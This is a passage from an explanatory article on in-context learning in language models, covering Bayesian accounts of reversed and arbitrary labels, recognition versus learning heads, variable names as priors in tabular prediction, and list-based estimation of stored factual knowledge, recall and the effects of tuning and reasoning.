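P(reversed) = p · 9ⁿ / (p · 9ⁿ + 1 − p)

A stronger prior for ordinary labels delays the switch without preventing it:

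| Examples | Prior 1% | Prior 1 in 10,000 | Prior 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.09% | 0.0009% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 3 | 88% | 7% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 99% | 40% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 86% | 6% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 98% | 35% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 83% |

If the reversed rule is made a hundred times less probable, the model needs about two more examples, since two examples multiply the odds by 81. Accuracy in each of these columns would stay flat, then climb quickly, then level off. A researcher who stopped at two examples would conclude that the model ignores labels.

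A rule with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero probability however many examples the prompt contains, because zero times 9ⁿ is still zero. Xie and colleagues account for this in their proof by assuming that the pattern in the prompt is one of those that generated the pretraining text. Lin and Lee likewise say that a model can learn a new skill if it sees enough examples and its prior for that skill is above zero.

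The same arithmetic explains several of the experimental results. With "0" and "1" as labels, neither assignment has an advantage, so both start at 50% and a single example raises the right one to 90%. Kossen's team found that models learned ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary ones more slowly and reversed ones slowest, which matches the arithmetic.

Examples can also be weak evidence. If a model judges the text correctly only 60% of the time, each example favours the right rule by 1.5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and a rule that starts at 1% probability needs twelve examples to pass 50%. That could be why small models seemed to ignore reversed labels, and why abstract labels worked poorly on inference tasks.

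Half of the random labels support the ordinary rule and half contradict it, so they give the model no reason to prefer the reversed rule. But a third possibility, that the labels are just noise, becomes more likely as contradictions accumulate. With the same assumptions and a 1% prior for noise, it is more probable than the ordinary rule after about ten examples. Random labels should therefore be nearly harmless in short prompts and harmful in long ones, which is what Lin and Lee found when they used more than 32 examples.

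### Retrieving a skill, then learning one

Lin and Lee turned this reasoning into a fuller mathematical model, in which pretraining tasks fall into clusters of similar tasks. Examples in a prompt change how much weight the model puts on each cluster and shift the centre of each cluster towards the task in the prompt. The reweighting dominates when examples are few, so the model retrieves an existing skill, but with many examples the shift dominates and the prior stops mattering. The proofs cover only simple linear functions, so they are more of an analogy for language models.

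The researchers did test the idea on GPT-4. They wrote examples of a "biased" addition, whose answers follow a different rule from the true sum, and counted how often GPT-4's answer matched each rule:

| Examples | Ordinary addition | Biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

The first two examples used the wrong kind of addition, but they still made GPT-4 much more likely to add correctly, because they showed that the task involved sums. With more examples, it switched to the biased rule. A curve that tracked only ordinary addition would rise and then collapse, without showing that the model had started following the rule in the examples.

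The theory also gives a possible reason why a single example sometimes lowers a score, as it did for every GPT-3 model on LAMBADA: the example can bring out the wrong skill. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 the English question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. The model was supposed to translate the second question, but it replied in Korean that bananas are yellow.

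Real models depart from the simple arithmetic in at least two ways. Multiplying odds gives the same result in any order, so if a model has seen equal numbers of ordinary and reversed examples, its predictions should not depend on which came first. Kossen's team tried several orders and got different predictions, which tended to favour whichever labelling was closer to the question. A model that allows for the rule to change partway through a document might reasonably favour the more recent labelling, so the result counts against the simplest version of the theory more than against Bayesian accounts in general.

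Evidence also builds up more slowly than it should. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) closely predicted real models' S-shaped curves from prior odds plus evidence, provided that each additional example counted for less than the one before.

### Whether learning is an advanced form of recognition

Pan's team raised the main objection to their own distinction. A large model that learns what "0" and "1" stand for may be matching the pattern in the examples to a concept it already has from pretraining. They write that this could count as "an advanced form" of task recognition. In the film review example, the model can already tell praise from complaint and needs only one bit of information, which number goes with which, however many examples the prompt contains.

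Under Xie's theory, the objection is correct. The model already gave some probability to every task it can do from examples, and learning a task is slowly recognising an improbable one. Recognising and learning would then differ only in degree, but the difference would still matter in practice, because the model needs many examples for a task with a tiny prior probability and almost none for a task with a large one.

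The private messages in Kossen and colleagues' study are a harder case for this view. Two of the researchers took messages they had sent each other, which could not have been in any training text, and tested whether models could identify who wrote each one. Every model except one small instruction-tuned version of Falcon did better than guessing, and LLaMA-2 improved with more examples. LLaMA-2 may well have learned in pretraining the general idea of telling authors apart by style, but it must have learned these two people's private writing habits from the prompt.

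Whether we call this learning depends on how broad a concept the model may start with, as it did with GPT-3's word puzzles. Label experiments can measure how much the answers depend on information in the pairs, which is more useful than settling that question for anyone trying to work out what pretraining supplied.

### Separate attention heads

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) also tested the distinction by looking inside models. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, they scored every attention head in six models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on how strongly it pushed the model towards the set of label words in the prompt and how strongly it favoured the correct label over the others in that set. They call the top scorers on the first measure recognition heads and the top scorers on the second learning heads, and there was little overlap between the two groups.

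Then they switched off the top 3% of each group, using prompts with eight examples from seven datasets:

- Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the allowed labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed with it.
- Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30 points but the share of allowed answers by only about 10. The models mostly still gave a valid label, but often the wrong one.

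Changing the examples similarly separated the two kinds of heads. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, so the model could learn nothing from the pairs, switching off the learning heads made almost no difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", switching off the recognition heads mattered much less. The recognition heads also tended to be the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied.

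Yang and colleagues use "recognition" more narrowly than Pan's team, to mean finding the set of possible answers but not knowing which review is positive. But in one experiment they took the output of the recognition heads from prompts with examples and added it to a prompt with none. This raised accuracy to about the level of an ordinary prompt with examples. The choice between the labels must have come from the weights, much as it did when Skianis and Likas edited a small model to produce antonyms.

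Learning heads had a much weaker effect on those classification tasks. They did better when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, which has no fixed list of answers to find.

So models have partly separate mechanisms for recognising a task and learning it. This doesn't answer Pan's objection, since a learning head could still work by connecting the examples to a concept the model already has.

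### Which parts of a rule a model recovers

We might expect a model that has learned a rule from examples to state the rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested this in *Beyond Prediction* with artificial rules. Each item had seven or eight attributes that could be low, medium or high. A hidden rule decided the item's label from a few of them, for instance by requiring all of them, or at least one, to have certain values. The prompts contained 100 or 200 labelled items, and the researchers checked that only one rule fitted them, so ambiguous evidence could not explain a wrong answer.

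The researchers asked four models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, to label new items and to state the rule. The models labelled 67% to 83% of the items correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers applied the stated rules to the same items, only 50% to 63% of the labels were correct.

No model ever named exactly the attributes that mattered. On average they named between 6.6 and 7.5 attributes, nearly all of those available, and they tended to allow too many values for each. Telling the models which attributes mattered helped a lot when the rule required every condition to hold, but hardly at all for the other kinds of rule. When told both the attributes and their values, they usually got the rule right, but for two of the three kinds of rule that information is the whole answer.

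The models must have used information from the prompt, since pretraining could not have taught them which attributes counted. They may have compared each new item with similar ones in the list, which would produce decent predictions without any rule. Or they may have held part of the rule in a form they couldn't put into words. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities because it only compares the models' answers with their explanations.

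The examples did contain enough information to work out the rule. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with only 7 billion weights to state such rules and predict labels, training it on one kind of rule. Before fine-tuning, the model had never stated a complete rule correctly. Afterwards, given only the examples, it did so 97% of the time on new rules of that kind, and 94% to 98% of the time on the two kinds it had not trained on.

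## Predicting numbers with and without the variable names

Labels such as "0" and "1" hide what the answers mean. Researchers can also hide what the inputs mean, which is easy when the inputs are numbers in a table. A table of used cars might include one with a fuel economy of 16, a mileage of 0 and a price of $95,595. A model can use what it learned about cars in pretraining if the prompt names these columns, but it has little except the numbers if a researcher renames them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and "Output".

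### The 2024 experiment

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, compared the two kinds of prompt on three public datasets, using up to three features from each:

| Number to predict | Features |
|---|---|
| An Indian student's chance of admission to a graduate programme | Grade average, GRE score, TOEFL score |
| An American's yearly medical costs | Smoker or not, body mass index, age |
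| The price of a used Toyota or Maserati in 2019 | City fuel economy, mileage, type of car |

They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 70B 10, 30 or 100 examples and tested them on 300 other rows of each dataset. Their main error measure was the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predicted and true numbers, which counts large misses heavily.

With 10 examples, the models did much better when they could see the variable names. With 100, they did about equally well either way. As a control, the researchers kept the names but replaced the true answers with random numbers. This gave the worst results, and more examples made them worse, so the models were learning from the answers in the prompt.

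Variable names helped the models predict medical costs and car prices but made almost no difference on admissions. Nafar and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less text about Indian students. But a GRE score of 311 is easy to recognise without its name, and the three admission features rise and fall together, so the names may have added little information.

The researchers also tested the models without examples, but they included the average and spread of the true answers in those prompts. A model would normally have to get these from examples, so the zero-shot scores shouldn't be plotted on the same curve as the scores with examples.

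For comparison, Nafar and colleagues fitted two standard statistical methods to the same examples. Ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of the features and keeps the weights small. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Neither can use the meaning of a column name. With 10 examples, and to a lesser extent with 30, language models given the column names generally beat both methods. By 100 examples, all the methods performed similarly. Nafar and colleagues ran ridge regression on its default setting and allowed the trees only two levels, so better-tuned versions might have done better.

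### Stored knowledge measured in examples

The vertical gap between the two curves is how much the names improve the score at a given number of examples. The horizontal gap is how many extra examples a model needs to make up for not having the names. If a model does as well with 10 examples and the names as with 30 examples and no names, the names were worth 20 examples. The horizontal gap is measured in examples whether the model is predicting dollars or probabilities.

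Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, used a similar measure for fine-tuning. They trained a model on some tasks with and without wording that described the task, then divided the area between the two accuracy curves by the height of the accuracy range that both curves covered. The wording was worth about 3,500 training examples on a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, and minus 424 on a test of word meanings.

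A simple formula shows what to expect of the horizontal distance. Suppose a learner has to estimate one number, such as the average price of a kind of car. It starts with a guess from stored knowledge and then sees k examples. Its estimate is

estimate = (m × prior guess + k × average of the examples) / (m + k)

where m is the number of examples that the guess counts for. Say the prior guess is $30,000, the examples average $40,000 and m is 10. The guess carries half the weight at k = 10 and one eleventh at k = 100.

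| Examples (k) | Weight of the guess | Estimate | Expected squared error, examples only | Expected squared error, guess and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $30,000 | – | 0.100 |
| 10 | 50% | $35,000 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 25% | $37,500 | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 9% | $39,091 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The last two columns assume that such guesses are typically as accurate as the average of ten examples. Errors are in units of the variance of a single example, so the error is 1/k without the guess and 1/(k + 10) with it. A learner with the guess and k examples therefore does as well as one with k + 10 examples and no guess. This ten-example advantage is the same for every k, even though the difference in error has almost vanished by 100 examples. So the models in Nafar and colleagues' experiment may still be using what they learned in pretraining when the curves meet at 100 examples.

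### Where real curves depart from the formula

This is an idealised learner. For comparison with real models, *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for five newer ones: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3 Flash. Each figure is the median R² across the 20 datasets, which cover subjects from soil strength to bike-share trips. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always giving the average answer, and negative for anything worse.

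| Examples | Five models, names shown | Five models, names hidden | Random forest | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.335 | −13.422 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.003 | −0.066 | −0.113 |
| 10 | 0.547 | 0.311 | 0.247 | 0.037 |
| 25 | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.528 | 0.386 |
| 50 | 0.849 | 0.762 | 0.747 | 0.509 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.532 |

Ma's team tuned the random forest for every dataset, and the language models still beat it easily when there were few examples. Without the variable names, the models did only slightly better than the forest with up to 50 examples and no better with 100. Most of their advantage must therefore have come from the names.

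If we draw straight lines between the points, 5 examples with names match about 12 without, 10 match about 23, and 25 match about 48. Fifty examples with names beat 100 without. The gap grows from 7 examples to 13, 23 and more than 50, whereas in the formula it is constant. Including the names was more like doubling the number of examples in the prompt than adding a fixed number.

One likely reason is that the formula describes a learner estimating a single number, while these models had to work out how up to 30 features combine. If a model can infer from the names which features are likely to matter, it can learn more from every example. The distances are rough, though, because the curves are almost flat near the top, where a small change in score changes the distance a lot. They also depend on the measure used. With a percentage error, the other measure Ma's team used, the first three distances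 are about 4, 12 and 30.

The formula also fails at zero examples. If the names were worth seven examples, models with names and no examples should do about as well as models with seven examples and no names. Instead, they did worse (−0.335) than models with five examples and no names (0.003). They seem to have known roughly how the features relate to the answer but not how much each one changes it.

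Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, found the same pattern more directly. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to guess the effect of each feature in three invented problems, one about the drop in pressure along a pipe. They described the setting but not the formula behind the data. The model got the direction of every real effect right and gave zero for every irrelevant feature, but its estimates of the sizes of the effects were inaccurate. A few examples can supply the sizes, so stored knowledge may help more with five examples than with none.

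Finally, the formula treats m as a fixed number, but m varies between models and tasks. Ma's team tested this with textbook formulas that have two inputs, such as the width and depth of a beam. The two inputs were always equal in the examples, so a model could tell them apart only by name. When the team swapped the names, the predictions usually reversed too.

The team then replaced some of the examples with ones that contradicted the names. With the names shown, five contradicting examples shifted the predictions on average only as far as about 2.4 did with the names hidden, so the names offset the effect of roughly two and a half examples. In these tests, the names accounted for 81% of Gemini 3 Flash's predictions but 4% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, and the examples accounted for the rest. On a formula for soil strength, the typical prediction followed the names even when all five examples contradicted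 them.

### When names mislead

Stored knowledge can also be wrong. Zou and Liu give a standard result for when a prior guess stops helping. In terms of the formula above, the guess helps up to

k = 1 / (d² − 2/m)

examples, where d is the error of the guess, measured in standard deviations of a single example. If d² is below 2/m, the guess helps at every k. With m = 10, a guess that is off by half a standard deviation helps up to 20 examples and does slight harm after that. A guess that is off by a full standard deviation helps with one example and hurts from the second.

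Zou and Liu tested this in practice with a method in the style of *AutoElicit* (2024). They asked a language model to guess the effect of each feature and give its uncertainty, then put both into an ordinary statistical model. The language model never saw the examples, so the statistical model weighed the guesses against them. On 18 outside datasets with 20 examples each, the guesses clearly helped on six, cutting the error by 1.7% to 7.4% compared with the best method that didn't use them. On four others, the guesses raised the error by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four contained synthetic data, and their descriptions didn't match how the data had been made.

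A model can't reliably estimate how much to trust its own guesses. Depending on the dataset, the models' 95% confidence ranges contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true effects, so a researcher who wants to know m has to measure it.

Wrong names reduced accuracy less in Ma and colleagues' study, where the models received the examples themselves. With five examples, correct names raised R² by 0.343 compared with no names. Moving the names to the wrong columns cut the gain to 0.046, and using names from an unrelated field lowered R² by 0.063. The models may have detected that the names didn't fit the values.

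### Memorised rows

The gain from names could also come from memory of the dataset itself. Bordt (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, found that language models had memorised many popular tables word for word. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such contamination matters when columns have meaningful names. Hiding the names could then block recall of particular rows as well as the use of general knowledge, and the horizontal distance would include both effects.

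Nafar and colleagues suspected that the numbers alone could also trigger recall. When they added features with hidden names, the models' predictions improved by amounts that didn't match how useful the features were. This didn't happen on the admissions data, which they thought the models were least likely to have seen.

Testing on data newer than the models reduces the risk of memorisation. Six of Ma and colleagues' datasets came out after all five models had finished training. In one version of the test, with five examples, feature names raised the score on all six, by between 0.01 and 0.37. Zou and Liu used 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026. The model's guesses cut the error by 5.8% with 20 examples and 2.2% with 50, but the gain had disappeared by 100. The model can't have memorised those sales, but it could have read a great deal about what makes a house expensive, which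 is the kind of stored knowledge the experiment is meant to measure.

### What hiding the names changes

Most tables have descriptive headings, so a model might do badly on a prompt full of "Feature 1" and "Feature 2" because the format is unusual. The names would then look more useful than they are. Some experiments make this worse by removing the layout along with the names. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) treats a prompt with neither as a poor baseline, so it keeps the layout and replaces each name with an identifier such as "feature_001".

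The strangeness of prompts with hidden names doesn't seem to explain much of the gain from real names. When Ma's team repeated their test with the same layout for both conditions, the gain from feature names was 0.305, compared with 0.334 in the original layout. Nafar and colleagues replaced the real names with ordinary but unrelated ones, such as "Married" for "Smoker Status". These prompts looked normal, but the models did no better than with hidden names.

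The opposite problem may be more serious, because values such as "male" and "female" can reveal what a column contains even when its name is hidden. Ma and colleagues replaced text values of this kind with codes in nine datasets. Adding the feature names then raised R² by 0.274, and restoring the original text raised it by another 0.214. If a researcher hides only the names, the model can still use some stored knowledge in both conditions, so the gap between the curves will understate how much it has.

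## Recovering stored facts with lists of examples

A prompt can also keep the names and leave out the question. The text "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" never mentions births, but its natural continuation is 1879, because the other numbers are the physicists' birth years. Wu, Khan and colleagues built a test of factual knowledge from such lists and ran it on 49 open models in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2025).

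They dropped the question because its wording affects the score. In earlier research on the positions people have held, "x is elected y" had worked better than "x has the position of y". But "elected" gives the model a hint, since it rules out professors and everyone else who never stood for election. If a researcher tries many wordings and keeps the best one, the score partly reflects that search, and the chosen wording may not work as well for another model.

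### How the test works

Wu and colleagues treat a fact as a subject (Einstein), a relation (date of birth) and an object (14 March 1879). The prompt lists 50 subjects with their objects, all linked by the same relation, and ends with the subject they want to test. Only spaces separate the items:

```
Albert Einstein 14 March 1879 Ernest Rutherford 30 August 1871
[47 more pairs] J.J. Thomson 18 December 1856 Max Planck
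```

They score the result in two ways. For the open-ended score, the model writes a fixed number of tokens, and the answer counts as correct if the right object appears among them. For the 100-option score, the model writes nothing. The researchers take the right object and 99 wrong ones from other facts with the same relation, and calculate how probable the model finds each. If an object has several tokens, they multiply:

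P(object) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

Suppose a model gives "19" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "39" a probability of 0.5. Its probability for 1939 is 0.3, and the answer is correct if none of the 99 other years has a higher probability. Random guessing would score 1%.

### One laureate's year of birth

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with Peter Grünberg, a physicist born in 1939. They gave Llama2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, two styles of prompt, one with the words "was born in" and one with only names and years.

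With the words and no examples, the model continued "Munich in 1939", which contains the right year but doesn't start with it. After two examples such as "Albert Einstein was born in 1879", it answered "1939" straight away. With only names and years, one example produced 2007 and four produced 1939. The researchers then replaced the correct examples with worse ones:

| Examples | Two examples with "was born in" | Four examples, names and years only |
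|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1939 | 1939 |
| Real people, mostly wrong years | 1939 | 2007 |
| People unknown to the model | 1939 | 2022 |

The words "was born in" make clear which fact is wanted, so the examples only have to show that the answer starts with a year, and they can use any year. In a bare list, the pairs also have to show which fact is wanted. After one pair, the model answered 2007, the year Grünberg won the Nobel Prize rather than the year he was born. Four correct pairs were enough for it to identify birth year as the intended link. This result covers only one laureate and one model. The researchers don't report bare lists of two or three pairs, so we can't tell exactly where the answer changed.

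Wu and colleagues match the two styles to Pan and colleagues' distinction, saying that examples serve task recognition when the prompt states the relation and task learning when it doesn't. The task learning claim is debatable because Llama2's pretraining data contained many birth years, so the list mostly helps it identify which familiar relation to use. This is close to what Pan's team called an advanced form of recognition.

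### The curve for Nobel laureates

To choose the length of the lists, the researchers tested several models on the birth years of 900 Nobel laureates, with five random draws of examples at each length. As the lists grew longer, the 100-option score rose and varied less between draws. For each model, the researchers found the number of examples needed to reach 95% of its score with 50 examples. Models with higher scores needed fewer examples, and 50 seemed enough for all of them.

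That mark can't show whether a hundred examples would work better than 50, because it is defined by the score at 50. The researchers therefore also gave Mistral-7B a longer list of 200 laureates and their years, and read off the probability it assigned to each correct year, much as Kossen and colleagues did with labels. The probabilities rose along the list and levelled off at an average of about 0.85. The correct years for a few laureates near the end still got low probabilities. The question was almost certainly clear after more than a hundred pairs, so the model was probably unsure of those particular years.

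### Lists against written prompts

For the main comparison, Wu and colleagues used four models and 12 relations, such as a country's capital or a film's original language. They compared the lists with prompts that people had written and prompts that a program had extracted from text:

| Prompt | Open-ended score | 100-option score |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted by a program | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Written by people | 0.45 | 0.71 |
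| List of 50 pairs | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The lists beat the human-written prompts by 16 points on the open-ended score but by only 7 on the 100-option score. A model can lose open-ended points for the form of its answer, but not when the options are fixed, so much of the lists' advantage must have come from showing what an answer looks like. The researchers attribute the remaining 7 points to the lists conveying the question better. This split is only approximate because the two scores also differ in difficulty, since a model can rank the right object first among 100 without being able to write it.

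The comparison also favours the lists because they had 50 examples and the written prompts had none. Some of the written prompts were poor. For example, one prompt meant to draw out what kind of thing something is was "[subject] means". On the relation for a player's position in a team, the written prompts scored 0.17 and the lists 0.43, but the gap may be due as much to the prompts as to the lists.

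Wu and colleagues ran a smaller but fairer experiment on one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme. They kept the number of examples the same and put a phrase stating the relation between each name and its answer. The phrases didn't help, and some models did better with the bare list. So once a prompt has enough correct pairs, naming the relation seems to add little.

### Unknown and incorrect examples

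The researchers then replaced 40 of the 200 laureates in the list with invented people and invented birth years, either scattered through the list or in one block. Mistral-7B gave the invented years probabilities close to zero, but its probabilities for the birth years of the real laureates around them barely changed. When the researchers instead gave 40 real laureates the wrong birth years, the probabilities for the correct years nearby fell sharply.

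The Bayesian account of in-context learning would predict this difference. A model has no expectation about an invented person's birth year, so pairing that person with a year is hardly evidence for or against any relation, but a wrong year for Einstein is strong evidence that the list isn't about births. The account also explains why Llama2 failed on Grünberg when all four people were unknown, since nothing in that list pointed to birth years in particular.

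Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, tested a related choice in ordinary few-shot prompts. They first checked which training questions a model could already answer, then built sets of five or six examples it got wrong, got right, or got about half right. These are the scores for Llama2-13B:

| Test | Unknown examples | Half-known | Known |
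|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (questions with several answers) | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| QAMPARI (same) | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| QUEST (same) | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 33.1 | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another) | 72.2 | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| SNLI (same) | 62.7 | 71.0 | 68.6 |

The half-known sets did best throughout, though often by less than a point. Lee and colleagues suggest that unknown examples encourage a model to make up plausible answers, while a mixture encourages it both to use what it has stored and to make educated guesses. The gaps are too small and uneven to support much theory, but they do mean that a few-shot score depends partly on whether the model already knew the answers to the examples, which researchers rarely report.

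### Storing a fact and producing it

A model with a low zero-shot score may never have stored the facts it was asked for, or it may have stored them and failed to produce them. If a list of examples raises the score, as it did for GPT-3 on trivia questions, the model must already have stored most of the extra correct answers.

After the curve levels off, a remaining error can mean either that the model hasn't stored the fact or that this kind of prompt doesn't bring it out. The plateau is therefore a lower bound on what the model has stored. *From Storage to Access* (2026) makes the same point about a model's single most likely answer.

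Even the lower bound assumes that correct answers come from memory, and with 100 options some of them don't. The average score on publication dates across Wu and colleagues' models was 0.99, although some of the models had well under a billion weights and can hardly have memorised so many dates. The models probably inferred many of the answers from the titles or the wrong options.

### Facts that never reach the output

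Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts that models don't state. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or who made a vehicle, and sampled 1,000 answers per question. They ranked the answers both by the model's own probabilities and by a small classifier, trained on other questions, that reads the model's internal state. They measured knowledge by pairing every right answer to a question with every wrong one and counting how often the right one ranked higher.

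One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer above the wrong one in three pairs, and the classifier did so in all eight. Across all the questions, the classifier found 40% more knowledge on average than the best method based on the model's probabilities.

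On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. The researchers had to add that answer to the candidates, so the result shows that the model can recognise the fact, which is easier than producing it. It is unclear how much of the fact a model must store to recognise it.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models a hint instead. When a model got a question wrong, the researchers supplied the first token of the right answer and let it continue. The prompts already contained five examples, so the models had seen the format. Among answers of at least two tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A plausible but wrong first token made the results worse.

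A hint can help a model guess an answer it hasn't stored, just as a person who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after hearing that it starts with P. To check for this, the researchers also gave four of the models a wrong start of the same type, which the model had rated about as likely as the right one. The models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the corrected errors therefore involved facts the models had stored, but guessing may account for many of the others.

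### Storage and recall in frontier models

*Inside-Out* required access to the models' internals, which companies don't usually give to outsiders. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used only the models' answers. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the article up to where the fact appears, a situation close to pretraining. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, the reverse of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

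GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

The scoring rules exaggerate the gap between stored and known facts. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each item, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to know only 66% (0.9⁴), even though storage and recall were equally good. Real answers about the same fact tend to be right or wrong together, so the true effect is smaller, but the rules alone would still produce some gap.

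The comparison of direct and reverse questions doesn't depend on those rules. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and no harder for the other four. The models must therefore have stored the link in a form that works in both directions, at least for recognising an answer.

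*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) suggests instead that models store the same fact separately for different kinds of task. A model that completes a Wikipedia sentence but fails the matching question would then lack the fact in the form the question needs. If so, storage and access are harder to separate than these experiments assume, and a list of examples measures what the model can retrieve when prompted with a list.

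### What chat tuning does to recall

Fourteen of Wu and colleagues' 49 models were versions of others that had been fine-tuned, mostly for chat. In 12 of the 13 comparisons they report, the tuned model had a lower 100-option score than its base model. The exception, a version of Mixtral, gained 0.003. The drop was tiny for one version of Llama-7B (0.699 to 0.693) and large for Gemma-7B (0.749 to 0.511). Two tuned versions of Mistral-7B scored 0.750 and 0.639, against 0.793 for the base model, so the size of the drop depends on the kind of tuning.

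Wu and colleagues conclude that tuning reduces the knowledge researchers can extract, which leaves open whether the facts are gone. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, found a case where most of the facts remained. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, and its score on general trivia fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. When they tested the same kind of facts with multiple-choice questions, the score barely changed.

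They then examined 300 trivia questions that the model had got right before the tuning and wrong afterwards. In 77% of them, the answer was in the wrong format or too long, so exact-match scoring marked it as an error. With four examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly again. A researcher with only the zero-shot scores would have concluded that the model had forgotten much of its general knowledge.

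Answer format can't explain most of the drops in Wu and colleagues' test, because their prompts contained 50 examples and the 100-option score doesn't depend on how an answer is written. The tuning may have weakened the model's memory of the facts. Or a bare list of names and dates may be unfamiliar input for a model trained to hold conversations. In that case, the facts are still stored, and a chat-style question might recover more of them.

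Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, attribute the loss of recall after instruction tuning to changes in the model's weights. In a competition to list all the correct objects for a subject and a relation, their base model scored 0.684 with examples and plain text completion, while its instruction-tuned version scored 0.568 through its chat interface. Both the model and the prompt style changed, so the scores alone don't show which caused the difference. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that after instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 models could no longer answer some knowledge questions but could answer others they had previously missed.

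Post-training can also target recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by rewarding it for correct answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA's test questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, which asks harder factual questions, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, perhaps because a model of that size hasn't stored most of those facts.

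### Reasoning as a way to recall

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Ma and Hewitt made it skip this step, before doing any training of their own, its TriviaQA score fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, even though most of the questions don't need any working out. Calderon and colleagues found that in models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by making stored facts easier to recall.

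Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why reasoning helps Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. When they replaced its reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from extra computation before the answer, regardless of the text's content.

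The content of the reasoning matters too. When asked for the 10th king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name if it answered directly, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got it right. The researchers then took the facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again answered correctly. Across the test questions, such lists of facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. This resembles Wu and colleagues' method, except that the model writes the related facts itself.

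False facts in the reasoning lower accuracy, much as wrong birth years did in the list of laureates. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of the reasoning texts that contained only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions could produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with a false fact were still less likely to end in the right answer.

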